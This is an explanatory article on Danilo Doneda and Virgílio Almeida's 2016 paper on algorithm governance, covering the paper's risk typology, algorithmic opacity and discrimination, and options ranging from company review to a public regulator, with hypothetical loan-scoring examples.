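# Danilo Doneda and Virgílio Almeida's "What Is Algorithm Governance?" (2016)

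## The article, its authors and the meaning of algorithm governance

"What Is Algorithm Governance?" is a four-page article by two Brazilians, the jurist Danilo Doneda and the computer scientist Virgílio Almeida. It appeared in the July–August 2016 issue of *IEEE Internet Computing*, a magazine for engineers and computer scientists (volume 20, number 4, pages 60 to 63). Machado (2018) gives these publication details in *Algoritmos, regulação e governança*, which reviews the early academic work on algorithm governance in Portuguese. The article discusses what harm algorithms can do and who should keep them in check, from the companies that run them to a possible public regulator.

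A search found no open copy of the article, so this account of its content depends on works that report it, which are of unequal weight. Machado, a specialist in economic law, summarises the article's proposals in one sentence and cites it once more on what algorithms can do. Andrade's undergraduate thesis in information systems, *Governança de algoritmos* (2023), draws on it for a point about the tools of governance. Almeida recalled the article's purpose six years after publication in *Virgílio Almeida* (2022), an interview with the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

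### A jurist and an engineer

Doneda came to algorithms through data protection law, the rules on what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. He worked with the jurist Stefano Rodotà at Italy's data protection authority, taught at several Brazilian universities and in 2006 published his doctoral thesis as a book on the passage from privacy to data protection, according to IDP's obituary notice, *Nota de Pesar* (2022). He worked on a data protection bill at the Ministry of Justice in 2010, according to the notice's English version, *Weighing Note*. Data protection law can change a program's results without changing its code, for example by requiring a company to collect less data or correct the data it holds.

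Almeida trained as an electrical engineer, earned a doctorate in computer science at Vanderbilt University in 1987 and became a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais. From 2011 to 2016 he was also Brazil's secretary for information technology policy, and in that role he headed the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br). The committee has 21 members, and no sector has a majority: nine are from government, four from business, four from non-governmental organisations and three from universities, and one is an internet expert appointed by the ministry. Almeida told Pesquisa FAPESP that as its head he avoided votes, because they divide people into camps, and looked for consensus even when it took longer.

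The two men met while Almeida was working in Brasília. Doneda also served as an adviser to the committee, according to OpenUM's undated biography *Danilo Doneda*. By Almeida's account, they wanted to apply the ideas of internet governance to algorithms, for example by having a commission of several sectors in each country set rules in advance that algorithms must follow.

That origin helps to explain why the title uses "governance" rather than "regulation" or "law". Almeida describes the internet as a space that does not belong to governments. Private telecommunications companies own the submarine cables, and the content and services come from society at large, so a government that wants workable rules has to involve the other parties in making them. Much the same is true of search engines and credit-scoring programs. Companies build and run them, often across borders, and may keep their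 workings secret.

### Algorithm and machine learning

An algorithm is a defined series of steps that turns input data into an output. Machado, following the computer scientist Donald Knuth, gives Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, from about 300 BC, as the earliest on record. Andrade repeats the usual comparison with a cooking recipe. The algorithms at issue here run on computers. For example, a bank's software might divide a loan applicant's monthly repayment by their monthly income and refuse the loan if the result is above 0.3.

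Even a program as small as the loan check contains a decision about people. Machado makes this point using a 1979 analysis by Robert Kowalski, who divided an algorithm into logic and control. The logic consists of the knowledge the algorithm uses and the conditions that determine which branch it takes. The control is the strategy the computer uses to reach the result, such as where it stores each piece of information. The loan check's limit of 0.3 belongs to the logic. Somebody at the bank chose that limit, and a different one would give the money to different people.

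In machine learning, software derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. A bank using it to assess loan applicants starts with records of past borrowers' income, debts and occupation, and whether they repaid. The software adjusts numerical weights until its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible, then applies those weights to new applicants. If there are many weights and they interact, the bank's employees may be unable to tell a rejected applicant which fact led to the decision. The weights can also change when the software is trained on new records.

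Doneda and Almeida meant both conventionally programmed software and software that learns. Machado cites them and the legal scholar Andrew Tutt for the observation that current algorithms can give unpredictable results, learn to solve problems and even program new algorithms. The "algorithm" of the title therefore covers more than artificial intelligence. Latzer and Just (2020), in *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet*, explicitly place conventionally programmed applications outside AI and say that the particular risks of AI concern only a subgroup of algorithmic systems, though a growing one. They also complain that few writers on the control of algorithms make clear which types they mean. The complaint is fair, because a bank can easily obey a rule that requires it to disclose its limit of 0.3, but the same rule means something quite different for a model with thousands of weights.

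### Governance of algorithms and governance by algorithms

Algorithm governance, as the 2016 article uses the term, covers the laws, policies, company practices and technical measures that control algorithms and their effects. Andrade reports from the article that some governance tools act on the data an algorithm needs rather than on the algorithm itself, and that data protection legislation already contains several of them. Also citing the article, Andrade says that some countries have rules on transparency and fairness that apply directly to algorithms and the platforms that run them. For the bank, a ban on using an applicant's home address would act on the data, while a duty to publish the lending criteria would apply directly to the algorithm. Doneda's field shows in this breadth, because it lets a country begin governing algorithms with laws it already has.

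Governance by algorithms, in contrast, means that algorithms themselves steer people's behaviour or choices. Almeida gives the examples of algorithms that decide which posts a digital platform shows its users, whether a customer gets a loan, and what route and price a transport app offers. He calls this steering "algorithmic governance", which is easily confused with the "algorithm governance" in the title of his article with Doneda, so "governance of algorithms" and "governance by algorithms" are safer terms.

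The distinction was already in use when they wrote. Musiani's *Governance by algorithms* (2013) reports on a May 2013 conference at New York University with a deliberately ambiguous name, "Governing Algorithms". The phrase can refer to people who govern algorithms or to algorithms that govern people. Musiani's own examples are of governance by algorithms. Google's ranking weighs, among other things, how many links point to a page and how many visits it receives, and so determines which information most people will see. Amazon's recommendations use item-to-item collaborative filtering, which finds items similar to each of the buyer's purchases, rather than customers similar to the buyer, and combines the results into a list. (Amazon's engineers had described the method in 2003 in *IEEE Internet Computing*, the magazine that later published Doneda and Almeida's article.) Both companies influence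 what people read and buy without forbidding anything, and the criteria they use are partly trade secrets.

Musiani mostly raised questions about the governance *of* algorithms. Should legal reasoning about these systems shift to how programmers code them? Should anyone push for regulation in particular fields, what would it look like, and would it be possible? These questions came from the conference's discussion paper, *Governing Algorithms*, in which Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013) raised a more basic doubt about whether "the algorithm" was a coherent thing to study at all. They observed that it had become something of a modern myth, and asked what algorithms actually do. Three years later, Doneda and Almeida took up the practical side of this discussion. They treated the algorithm as definite enough to be subject to rules and set out who might make them.

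The two kinds of governance are connected, because the case for controlling algorithms depends on what algorithms do to people. Latzer and Just see research on governance by algorithms as establishing the opportunities and risks, which researchers on governance of algorithms then use to consider whether and how to intervene. The philosopher John Danaher sets aside the familiar worries about privacy and argues that reliance on algorithms in public decisions threatens the legitimacy of those decisions. On that view, even an accurate algorithm could need governing. Almeida has since moved the two ideas closer together. In *Thinking of Algorithms as Institutions* (2025), Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras describe algorithms as architectures that organise interactions between machines and humans.

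### The article among the early literature

Machado's review shows how the article looked to a reader of the whole field shortly after it came out. Machado searched four databases (Web of Science, Scopus, Google Scholar and Scielo) in Portuguese and English for "algorithmic governance", "algorithmic regulation", "govern by algorithms" and "algorithmic governmentality", then followed up the references in the results. Machado excluded blogs, newspaper columns and technical papers with no link to the social sciences or humanities. That left 45 publications, one from 2011 and the rest from 2013 onwards. Machado sorted them by theoretical tradition where possible and otherwise by topic, relying on each author's stated approach or, if none was stated, on the publication's arguments, jargon and references. Machado calls this map of the field limited and preliminary.

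"What Is Algorithm Governance?" is listed under "self-regulation, regulatory governance and the public sector". Other works in this category include a 2015 study by Florian Saurwein, Natascha Just and Michael Latzer, which weighed the options for regulating algorithms against the risks, and one by Tutt, who wanted the most complex algorithms to need official approval before release. All three works address the practical problem that an algorithm can do harm and somebody has to be given the job of preventing it.

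Much of the other literature started from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how power operates through everyday practices of watching, sorting and recording people, as well as through state commands. People who know that an institution observes and classifies them begin to adjust their conduct. Writers in this tradition speak of "algorithmic governmentality", which Maia and Anelli, in *Perspectivas críticas sobre a governamentalidade algorítmica*, explain as power exercised through algorithms that modify people's surroundings to alter their behaviour. Even the idea of the algorithm can have such effects. Beer (2017), in *The social power of algorithms*, examines how people invoke it to promote a vision of calculated objectivity.

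The difference shows in a case from Machado's review, Lucas Introna's study of the plagiarism-detection software Turnitin as a form of governance over academic writing. A Foucauldian scholar asks how students come to write, and to see themselves as writers, once they expect the software to check every essay. Someone with Doneda and Almeida's concerns would first ask how often the software accuses innocent students, whether those students can see the grounds, and who is responsible for mistakes. A university could act on the answers to those questions within a year. The Foucauldian findings would be harder to act on, though they may reveal an effect that no complaints procedure would detect.

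Machado, following the legal scholar Karen Yeung, calls the Foucauldian tradition the main one to have adopted the vocabulary of algorithmic governance. However, Machado's own lists describe nine works under Foucault and ten under the heading that includes Doneda and Almeida, counting a collection of seven papers as one work. The two groups also overlap. Machado places the Brazilian sociologist Sergio Amadeu da Silveira among the Foucauldians, but Silveira ends with guidelines for controlling the algorithms that public authorities use.

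Machado doubts that this was a new school of thought. In the 1990s and 2000s, Julia Black and other legal scholars had already begun to treat regulation as the work of many public and private bodies rather than the state alone. Researchers in established traditions could then apply their existing work to algorithms under a shared vocabulary. Doneda and Almeida fit this explanation well, since one came from data protection and the other from a committee on which government holds nine of the 21 seats.

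The strongest challenge to their approach in Machado's survey came before the article, in Introna's paper for the 2013 conference. Introna argued that an algorithm has its effects only as part of a larger arrangement of people, practices and machines, so rules aimed at the algorithm alone, such as a duty to open its code, may miss their purpose. This objection is strong against any scheme that covers only the code, but weaker against Doneda and Almeida, who counted rules on data among the tools of governance and looked to the companies that run the software for review and accountability.

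## The risks that algorithms pose

Doneda and Almeida list nine risks, and they probably borrowed the list. Hugo Leonardo Gomes da Silva's undergraduate thesis (2023), which shares its main title with Andrade's, reports it in full: manipulation, bias, censorship, social discrimination, violations of privacy, violations of property rights, abuse of market power, effects on cognitive capabilities, and growing heteronomy (living by rules that come from outside, the opposite of autonomy). Andrade gives only the first six, in the same order. Both students wrote at the Federal University of Pernambuco in 2023 under the same supervisor, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence of what the article says than if they had no connection.

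Saurwein, Just and Latzer listed the same nine risks in *Governance of algorithms* (2015), ten months before Doneda and Almeida's article came out, and credited the list to a 2014 work by Latzer and others. The order differs only in that Doneda and Almeida put social discrimination ahead of privacy. Two teams working separately might both think of privacy and discrimination, but they would be very unlikely to both put "heteronomy" last. Gomes da Silva says that "some studies" had identified the risks but doesn't name the studies.

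### The nine risks

The table uses the short names from Saurwein and colleagues and gives one typical way in which each risk arises.

| Risk | How it can arise |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Website owners tailor their pages to win a higher rank than they deserve, or a service orders its results to suit itself |
| Bias | A service keeps showing people more of what they chose before, so they see less variety and a distorted picture of the world |
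| Censorship | A filter against spam or unsuitable content also blocks legitimate material |
| Violation of privacy rights | A service records what individuals do in order to predict what they want |
| Social discrimination | A score or forecast puts members of one group at a disadvantage |
| Violation of property rights | A news aggregator displays publishers' work without paying for it |
| Abuse of market power | A dominant search engine places its own services above those of competitors |
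| Effects on cognitive capabilities | People stop practising a skill, such as remembering facts, because software does it for them |
| Heteronomy | People hand over so many decisions that they lose control of the technology |

Saurwein and colleagues treat risks and benefits as tightly linked. Privacy is an example, because a music service cannot recommend songs to a listener without knowing what that listener has played. By 2015, responses to the risks varied widely. Disputes over news aggregation and search had led to a German copyright law in 2013 and a European court ruling against Google on privacy in 2014, but Saurwein and colleagues found no measures addressing heteronomy.

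Heteronomy is the vaguest entry, but it may be the closest to the article's own concern. According to Gomes da Silva, Doneda and Almeida warned that algorithms can remove people from a chain of decisions, and that this can be dangerous even when the results are valuable. Musiani describes a double automation, in which software analyzes the data and the results then trigger the decision. For example, a loan officer who once read each file now sees only the software's decision, and may later be left out entirely. Stock exchanges faced an acute form of the problem early, and Saurwein and colleagues note that they introduced warning systems for automatic trading that gets out of control.

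The list has gaps because it was drawn up for "algorithmic selection", meaning internet services that automatically pick out pieces of information and assign relevance to them, such as search engines, spam filters, credit scores and computerised share trading. This does not include a program that steers a car or sets the dose of a drug, and none of the nine entries is physical injury. An article about algorithms in general needed a wider list. Pricing software is also hard to place on the list. Andrade describes programs that set prices using competitors' prices and customer data, and that can keep prices high without any agreement between the companies. This harms buyers much as an abuse of market power would, but no single company has to be dominant.

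### Manipulation

Manipulation can refer to people manipulating an algorithm or to a company using one to manipulate people. Saurwein and colleagues write mostly about the first when they discuss protection. They describe a digital arms race in which content providers adjust their material to do well in search results, recommendations and filters, while the services change their software to stop them. In this case, the service and its users both want honest results. Machine learning has given attackers another method, data poisoning, in which they slip false examples into the data the software learns from.

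When the company running the algorithm manipulates users, its interests diverge from theirs. The simplest way to manipulate them is through ranking. Suppose a travel site has 200 hotels in a city and shows ten on the first page. Few travellers will read all twenty pages, so the order determines which hotels they compare. If the site moves a hotel up because the hotel pays a higher commission, more people will book it, even though the site hasn't lied and every other hotel is still available. Almeida and colleagues argue more generally that recommendations connect people's preferences with their choices by determining what gets their attention.

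The site can also personalise the order for each user. It records what a traveller has looked at and bought, estimates how likely that person is to book each hotel, and puts the hotel with the highest expected commission at the top. It then uses each click to improve the next estimate. Advertising works in a similar way across many sites. According to the US advocacy group Public Knowledge, targeting software compiles behavioural data from web pages and apps into "proxy identities", which may not represent the real person, and this can lead to manipulation and exploitation. For example, an advertiser could aim high-interest loans at people whose browsing suggests they are short of money.

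It is hard to say where steering users becomes manipulating them. Every list needs an order, and even an alphabetical one favours the hotels near the top. A reasonable test is whether users would object if they knew what the order was for. Most travellers would accept a ranking by guest reviews, but many would feel cheated by a secret ranking by commission. Outsiders often cannot apply this test because they do not know the criteria.

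By 2016 there was good reason to believe that algorithms influenced people, but this was not yet proof of harm. Saurwein and colleagues could cite studies from 2004 and 2010 on how recommendations affect what consumers buy, a 2013 study of Google's rankings, and work on the effect of Facebook's News Feed on the news business. But a buyer who follows a recommendation and likes the product has not been harmed. To show harm, a researcher must also show that people chose worse than they otherwise would have, or that someone else was worse off as a result. Saurwein and colleagues acknowledged that limited knowledge of the risks made it difficult to choose the right form of governance.

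The evidence has grown a great deal since 2016. A later review, *8%-10% of algorithms are ‘bad’*, found enough studies of recommender algorithms to survey, including whole subdisciplines on algorithmic discrimination and fake news. Accusations against these systems by then included health problems and even liability for terrorist attacks. The percentage in the review's title suggests that harm is real but far from universal. It doesn't measure how many people are harmed, because one bad ranking on a large platform can reach more people than hundreds of good ones elsewhere.

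### Bias and discrimination

In the Zurich typology, Saurwein and colleagues use "bias" to mean shrinking variety rather than prejudice. The term covers echo chambers, in which people hear mainly views like their own, and filter bubbles, in which personalisation hides other views. A reader who opens several articles about burglary receives more of them and may conclude that burglary is rising. Just and Latzer (2016), in *Governance by Algorithms*, call such effects "reality construction". The typology lists unfair treatment of groups separately, as social discrimination. Both Brazilian theses blur the two categories by translating "bias" as *preconceitos* ("prejudices"), and most people who now speak of algorithmic bias mean discrimination.

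An algorithm can discriminate without any information about the group a person belongs to. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, 800 of whom would repay. A model approves applicants by postcode alone, even though repayment does not vary by postcode.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 800 |
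| Applicants in approved postcodes | 600 | 300 |
| Good borrowers who get a loan | 480 (60%) | 240 (30%) |
| Good borrowers the model refuses | 320 | 560 |

In every postcode, 80% of applicants repay, so the 600 approved members of A include 480 good borrowers and the 300 approved members of B include 240. A reliable applicant from A is twice as likely to get a loan as an equally reliable one from B. Group is not an input, but postcode acts as a proxy for it because the two groups live in different places.

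The bank could easily miss this. If it checks only the people who received loans, it will find that 80% of each group repaid and may conclude that the model is fair. The unfairness is among the people it refused, and the bank never sees whether they would have repaid. The bank also gains nothing from the rule, because 80% of all applicants would have repaid, so it could have done as well by choosing borrowers at random.

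Software could arrive at such a useless rule by learning from the bank's past decisions instead of from repayments. If loan officers used to favour certain districts, the model that best reproduces their decisions will favour those districts too. Andrade relates this to the old computer science saying "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that biased data produce biased results. The case is harder if people in the approved postcodes do repay more often, because the bank then has a commercial reason for its rule. The question is then whether that reason justifies refusing so many good borrowers in group B.

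Algorithms can produce these outcomes even when their programmers are not prejudiced. Andrade reports a definition of "disparate impact" as unequal results from an algorithmic system, whether or not anyone who built or ran it intended them. The term fits the loan example better than "prejudice" does, and under this definition a company cannot answer the charge simply by pointing to its good intentions.

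Algorithms can discriminate without using a proxy if they are less accurate for some groups. Andrade cites the Gender Shades project, which showed that facial recognition from large technology companies made more mistakes on darker faces, especially those of women. Gomes da Silva recounts that Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him, though human mistakes in the investigation also contributed. The city's police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the police used it almost exclusively on Black suspects. Almeida has continued to stress this risk, warning in his interview with Pesquisa FAPESP that digital tools could increase discrimination and social inequality.

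### Opacity

Opacity makes most of the nine risks harder to detect, though it is not one of them. The traveller cannot see that commission determined the ranking, and theborrower cannot see that the postcode determined the refusal. According to Gomes da Silva's account of the article, algorithms now work at a scale and complexity beyond human capacity, and people can hardly predict or explain the results. But even when a company understands a result, outsiders may be unable to explain it.

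Some algorithms are opaque because of trade secrecy. A bank's employees may know its whole lending formula but keep it from applicants and competitors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Scholarship Research Reporter* (2017) lists both intellectual property protection and computational complexity as reasons algorithmic processes can seem inscrutable. Secrecy serves a company's own interests, but it can also make manipulation by outsiders harder. If a search engine published its exact criteria, website owners would use them to raise their rankings.

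Large systems of interacting algorithms can be opaque even to the people who run them. Machado describes how algorithms grew from simple, predictable procedures for arithmetic into parts of long, branching programs that large teams manage and that interact with other algorithms over vast databases. PageRank, the link-counting method that Google's founders described in 1998, could be explained in a sentence. A modern loan decision may be much harder to follow, even if no step involves machine learning. The bank's program might use a credit score from one company, whose own program relies on an address check from another. Each company can explain its part, but nobody can readily tell the applicant why the loan was refused.

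Machine learning adds another difficulty because the software changes how it works as it takes in data. Andrade quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who described learning algorithms as algorithms that make other algorithms. If a bank retrains its model in June on new repayment records, an explanation of the model that was correct in March may no longer hold.

Machado, following Tutt, says that many such algorithms are opaque by nature because their mathematics is extremely non-linear and non-deterministic. Non-linearity matters more, because it makes the effect of one fact depend on others. For example, an extra 1,000 reais of income might help an applicant with few debts and make no difference to one with many. With thousands of such interactions, no single weight has a meaning that an employee could explain. An algorithm can be opaque without being non-deterministic, which means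 giving different outputs for the same input. Developers can be unable to explain a trained model's answer even if it is the same every time.

Researchers can now partly trace how large models turn input into output, but developers still cannot fully explain why a model produced a particular answer, even with access to every weight. A court that orders a company to open its files can therefore end trade secrecy, but the files may not contain the explanation the court wanted.

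## Governance options from company review to a public regulator

In Machado's summary, Doneda and Almeida propose that companies first set up internal reviews of their algorithms and adopt standards of transparency and accountability. If this does not bring the expected results, the state can create a body specifically to regulate algorithms. Andrade reports that the article also covers rules on data. Doneda and Almeida want governance to reduce an algorithm's undesirable results while preserving its effectiveness. The place of purely technical measures in the proposal is less certain, because Gomes da Silva describes a range of options from strictly legal to purely technical but does not attribute it to the article.

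The table shows what each option could do about the bank whose model approves loan applicants by postcode. It lists them from least to most state involvement, but the order is approximate because a law could also require companies to test, disclose or review.

| Option | Who acts | What it could do about the postcode rule |
|---|---|---|
| Technical measures | The bank's engineers | Show that a different postcode would have changed the decision |
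| Rules on data | The bank, under data protection law | Take the postcode out of the model |
| Transparency and accountability standards | The bank, alone or with other lenders | Publish approval rates for both groups and name a manager who answers for them |
| Internal review | A team at the bank that did not build the model | Stop the model before the bank uses it |
| Government body | Public officials | Order the bank to drop the rule and look for similar rules at other banks |

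### Technical measures

Engineers can ask how a model works overall or why it produced a particular result. Ansgar Koene and colleagues warn in the European Parliamentary Research Service study *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019) that these questions may need quite different methods. To understand the whole system, engineers can review its design and code, analyse the input data, compile statistics on the outcomes, or test how sensitive the outcomes are to each input.

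A sensitivity test can also explain a single decision. An engineer reruns a refused loan application with only the postcode changed. If the model now approves the loan, the postcode made the difference. The engineer doesn't need to interpret the model's weights to find this out. The test is harder when facts interact, because changing one at a time can miss a combination that matters, and twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations.

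Outcome statistics would show the bank that it approves 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B, but not whether the refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, it could lend to 100 of them chosen at random. About 80 would repay, the same share as in the approved postcodes. The bank would take on about 20 bad loans to learn that postcode doesn't predict repayment.

Tests cannot determine what the bank should do with the results. The European Parliamentary Research Service treats technical accountability as largely a question of whether a system behaves as specified, and does not include redress for the people affected. If the bank specifies that the software should favour certain districts, software that does so passes. Outsiders also usually need the developers' help, or at least a test copy, to use methods for understanding the whole system.

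### Rules on data

A rule on data does not require anyone to explain the model. An inspector can check whether the postcode is among the inputs, and can easily check again each time the bank retrains the model. An applicant whose file shows a debt they have already paid can also use such a rule to demand a correction, without knowing how heavily the model weighed the debt. This is the strongest argument for Doneda and Almeida's interest in data, and it answers much of the worry that nobody can interpret a learned model.

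In the loan example, the bank would lose nothing by dropping the postcode, since choosing borrowers at random works as well. With random selection, about 450 of its 900 borrowers would come from each group, and reliable applicants from both groups would have the same chance of getting a loan.

Removing an input fails when other inputs carry the same information. Even if a rule banned the use of postcodes, the bank's model might infer an applicant's district from their school or employer. Rules on data can also conflict. To find that it approves half as many applicants from group B, the bank must know who belongs to group B, but data protection law generally pushes organisations to hold less of such information. A law could let the bank collect it only for testing and keep it out of the model, at some risk to applicants' privacy.

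The European Parliamentary Research Service was less optimistic about existing data law than Doneda and Almeida appear to have been in 2016. It concluded that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU law that took effect in 2018, was unlikely to be enough to make algorithms transparent and accountable.

### Transparency and accountability standards

Publishing the code behind a learned model may reveal little about the model. The bank may train its model with the same program that many other companies use, since the weights set the model apart. Publishing the weights as well would let an expert reproduce a decision, but not necessarily explain it. Koene and colleagues conclude that releasing source code would often not provide meaningful transparency. They also point out that outsiders might reconstruct personal data from a published model, and that frequent updates make publication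 harder.

Companies can instead disclose what an algorithm does. Koene and colleagues consider this feasible, whereas requiring companies to show how a modern system reaches its results might significantly limit the use of advanced techniques. The public would learn more about the bank from its approval rates by group and postcode than from thousands of weights.

Publishing code is still worthwhile when the algorithm is simple, such as a fixed limit on repayments. Tutt's classification, which Machado summarises, could help to decide which algorithms qualify. It distinguishes simple algorithms that always behave predictably ("white box"), simple algorithms that do not always do so ("grey box"), and learning systems whose results are very hard or impossible to explain ("black box"). A standard could require code for the first two and results for all three.

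Disclosure does little unless somebody has to answer for what it reveals. Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023), in *State of the Evidence*, list public registers of algorithms as a form of transparency, along with source code, information requests and model cards (short documents that describe a model). City governments have taken up registers in recent years, but according to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which assesses one city's register, they need more work before they are transparent enough to support accountability. A resident might learn from a register entry that the city uses a program to select households for inspection, but the entry would not help much if it left out how often the program is wrong and which official can reverse its decision.

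Accountability standards are meant to fill that gap by assigning a duty to a person or organisation. But several companies may contribute to one result. If the bank relies on a credit score from another company, each can blame the other. A workable standard would make the bank answer to the applicant for the whole decision and leave it to recover its costs from the supplier.

Introna objects that rules aimed at the algorithm alone may miss their purpose, even when disclosure is complete. In Machado's account, Introna argues that an algorithm does not simply carry out its programmers' intentions, because the setting in which it works keeps changing. The loan example shows how a disclosure rule could fail for this reason. Suppose half of the 700 group B applicants in refused postcodes hear about the refusals and stop applying. The bank now receives 650 applications from the group and still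 approves 300. Its published approval rate for the group rises from 30% to 46%, although the bank approves no more loans than before and the code has not changed.

However, a rule can do some good without controlling the whole setting. Banning the postcode would open loans to people in group B no matter how the bank's staff use the software. The objection is more useful as advice on what a good standard should also measure, such as how many people apply from each district and how often employees overrule the model. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* supports this, since it holds that judging an algorithmic tool's safety or fairness requires methods that examine the wider system around it. Almeida and colleagues also come closer to Introna's position when they treat algorithms as institutions. In Andrade's account of their earlier work, treating algorithms this way gives citizens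 a claim to know how, when and for what purpose someone designed an algorithm that affects them.

### Internal review

A company's own reviewers can see the code, the data and the records of refused applicants, question the people who built the model, and act before anyone is harmed. Machado reports that Saurwein and colleagues wanted self-regulation to include methods of risk analysis, which would give reviewers a list of specific dangers to look for.

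The weakness of company review is that the company bears the cost of fixing what its reviewers find. A bank would probably drop a postcode rule that earns it nothing, but if people in the approved postcodes repaid slightly more often, the reviewers would have to ask their employer to give up income for fairness. The European Parliamentary Research Service saw some movement towards self-regulation by 2019, but judged that much of it was a response to reputational threats after reports by whistleblowers and investigative journalists. A bank may never face such a threat, because applicants it refuses seldom learn how it treated others.

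Outside audits can supply some of the missing pressure. Andrade describes a 2019 study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini of commercial AI products whose biased results auditors had made public. Audited products tended to be significantly less biased than unaudited ones. This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns audits with public results. A report that stays inside the company would not put the same pressure on managers. Auditors may also lack formal access to a system's inner workings, so they can measure its results but may struggle to find the cause.

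According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, "audit" has no settled meaning for algorithms and can refer either to a company's self-assessment or to a rigorous review by independent experts with access to the data. The bank could therefore announce that its model had passed an audit after its own staff filled in a questionnaire. Andrade similarly warns that when regulation is appealing but ineffective, the problem can continue while the public believes it is solved.

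Algorithmic impact assessments are meant to catch problems earlier. The organisation documents how it built a system and whom the system might harm, so that it can reduce the harm. Canada's government requires these assessments from federal agencies that use algorithms. Andrade reports that Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argue that an assessment creates accountability only if it goes to a forum that can examine it and demand changes. Without such a forum, the organisation can leave out inconvenient facts. The bank, for example, might assess the risk of bad loans in detail and never mention the reliable applicants it refuses.

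A company could also put a person back into the decision, which would seem to address Doneda and Almeida's concern about algorithms that remove people from it. Several governments have done this. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. In a 2022 criticism summarised by Andrade, Ben Green objects that lawmakers have adopted human oversight without evidence that people can do it well. A loan officer who sees only the model's refusal and has two minutes for each file will probably confirm it. Reviewers should therefore check how often officers overrule the model and whether they are right when they do.

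Liability addresses the problem of weak incentives more directly. The European Parliamentary Research Service discusses a proposal to make companies pay for harm even without proof of fault, with the level of liability depending on how transparent and how critical the system is. A company would then save money by finding its own mistakes early. But someone still has to notice the harm and bring a claim, which is unlikely when the harm is not getting a loan.

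### A government body

A public regulator could order changes that internal reviewers can only recommend. It could also compare records across companies. If ten banks buy the same faulty credit-scoring system, each bank's reviewers see a few odd refusals, while a regulator with all ten sets of records might see a pattern.

The European Parliamentary Research Service describes regulatory powers that range from light to strict. A regulator could offer developers low-cost incentives to improve their designs, or monitor whether they follow good standards. At the strict end, it would test algorithms before companies may sell or use them, as Tutt proposed for the most complex ones. Approval in advance prevents more harm than a later penalty, but it suits a stable product better than a model that keeps learning. If the bank retrains its model after the regulator has approved it, someone must decide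 whether the approval still counts. Repeating every test would be slow, but the approval would be almost worthless if the regulator repeated none of them.

A regulator also needs access to the algorithms it oversees. According to Machado, a 2016 study of content regulation by Ben Wagner found that authorities often could not access the algorithms they needed to examine, so they could not tell whether legal rules were working. A new agency would face the same problem unless the law let its staff demand records and run tests. It would also need staff who could understand what they received, and would have to compete with technology companies to hire them.

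According to Machado's summary, Doneda and Almeida propose a body devoted to algorithms. It is not obvious that a country needs one, since a banking supervisor already understands credit and a health regulator already understands drug doses. The European Parliamentary Research Service sees arguments both for treating algorithms as one regulatory category and for regulating them as parts of other technologies. At a minimum, it wants strong coordination so that agencies facing similar algorithms can learn from one another. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) suggests giving the job across Europe to ENISA, the EU's existing cybersecurity agency. That would save time, but expertise in protecting systems from attackers is of limited use in judging whether a loan model is fair.

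Governments can also influence algorithms through the contracts they sign as customers. Andrade describes work by Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese on public contracts that require suppliers to disclose information about their systems or submit to audits. A city that buys software can insist on such terms without any new law. These contracts do not bind a private bank that sells nothing to the state, but Ben Dor and Coglianese expect them to encourage other companies to adopt similar measures to keep up with their industry.

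### Deciding when self-regulation has failed

According to Machado's summary, a public regulator could follow company review if self-regulation does not bring the expected results. The summary does not specify how to measure those results, when they are due or who judges them.

Whether self-regulation is judged to work could depend on the measure chosen. The bank could truthfully report that a review team had examined its model, that 80% of borrowers in each group had repaid and that no applicant had complained. By those measures self-regulation works, even with the postcode rule still in force. A fair test would have to examine the people the bank refused, and the bank holds most of the evidence about them.

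The companies should not be the judges, since they would be deciding whether to subject themselves to a regulator. A legislature has the authority but may act only after a scandal. A data protection authority has relevant experience, but mainly with one part of the problem. Almeida's idea of a national commission drawn from several sectors would fit the article's thinking. Businesses could not outvote the other members of a commission built like Brazil's internet committee, but if it worked by consensus, as Almeida preferred, they might have considerable power to delay decisions.

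Starting with companies made sense in 2016. Researchers still knew little about how common the various harms were, so a new regulator would have had to guess which algorithms to examine. Companies could begin at once, and the prospect of a regulator might have made them take the work seriously. But that prospect puts little pressure on companies if nobody has said when a regulator would be created. A government could increase the pressure by announcing in advance the conditions for creating one. For example, it could require banks to publish approval rates by group every year, have an independent body check them, and commit to creating a regulator if unexplained gaps remain after three years.

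The European Parliamentary Research Service set out four policy options that a government could pursue together, without first waiting for companies to fail to regulate themselves. The options cover public awareness, including support for watchdogs and whistleblowers; accountability for algorithms in the public sector; regulatory oversight and legal liability in the private sector; and global coordination. The study also found that market pressure from customers and competitors was mostly ineffective, which weakens the case for waiting. The researchers were more hopeful about industry standards, which could later form the basis of joint regulation by companies and the state, but they expected the first international standards to take between one and a half and four years.

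Its separate treatment of the public sector points to a gap in the sequence Machado reports, which starts with companies. A welfare office or police force may build and run its own algorithm. The people affected by that algorithm usually cannot switch to another provider, and a regulator would have to be independent enough to overrule another part of the state.

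## Use of the article in Brazil and Latin America

Machado, Andrade and Gomes da Silva all cite the article. Machado summarizes Doneda and Almeida's proposal in one sentence without adopting it, as is appropriate in a literature review. Machado also cites the article, together with Tutt, for a general remark about unpredictable software that many other works could have supported equally well. Gomes da Silva takes the nine risks from the article. That list probably came from Saurwein, Just and Latzer in Zurich, so the article passed their typology on to Brazilian student work.

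Andrade comes closest to using the article's argument that rules on data are a form of algorithm governance, because he treats data protection law as part of the subject. None of the three appears to test the article's proposal to begin with company review and keep a regulator in reserve. Two of them were undergraduates with the same supervisor. Their citations are evidence that Brazilians read the article, but not that it changed policy.

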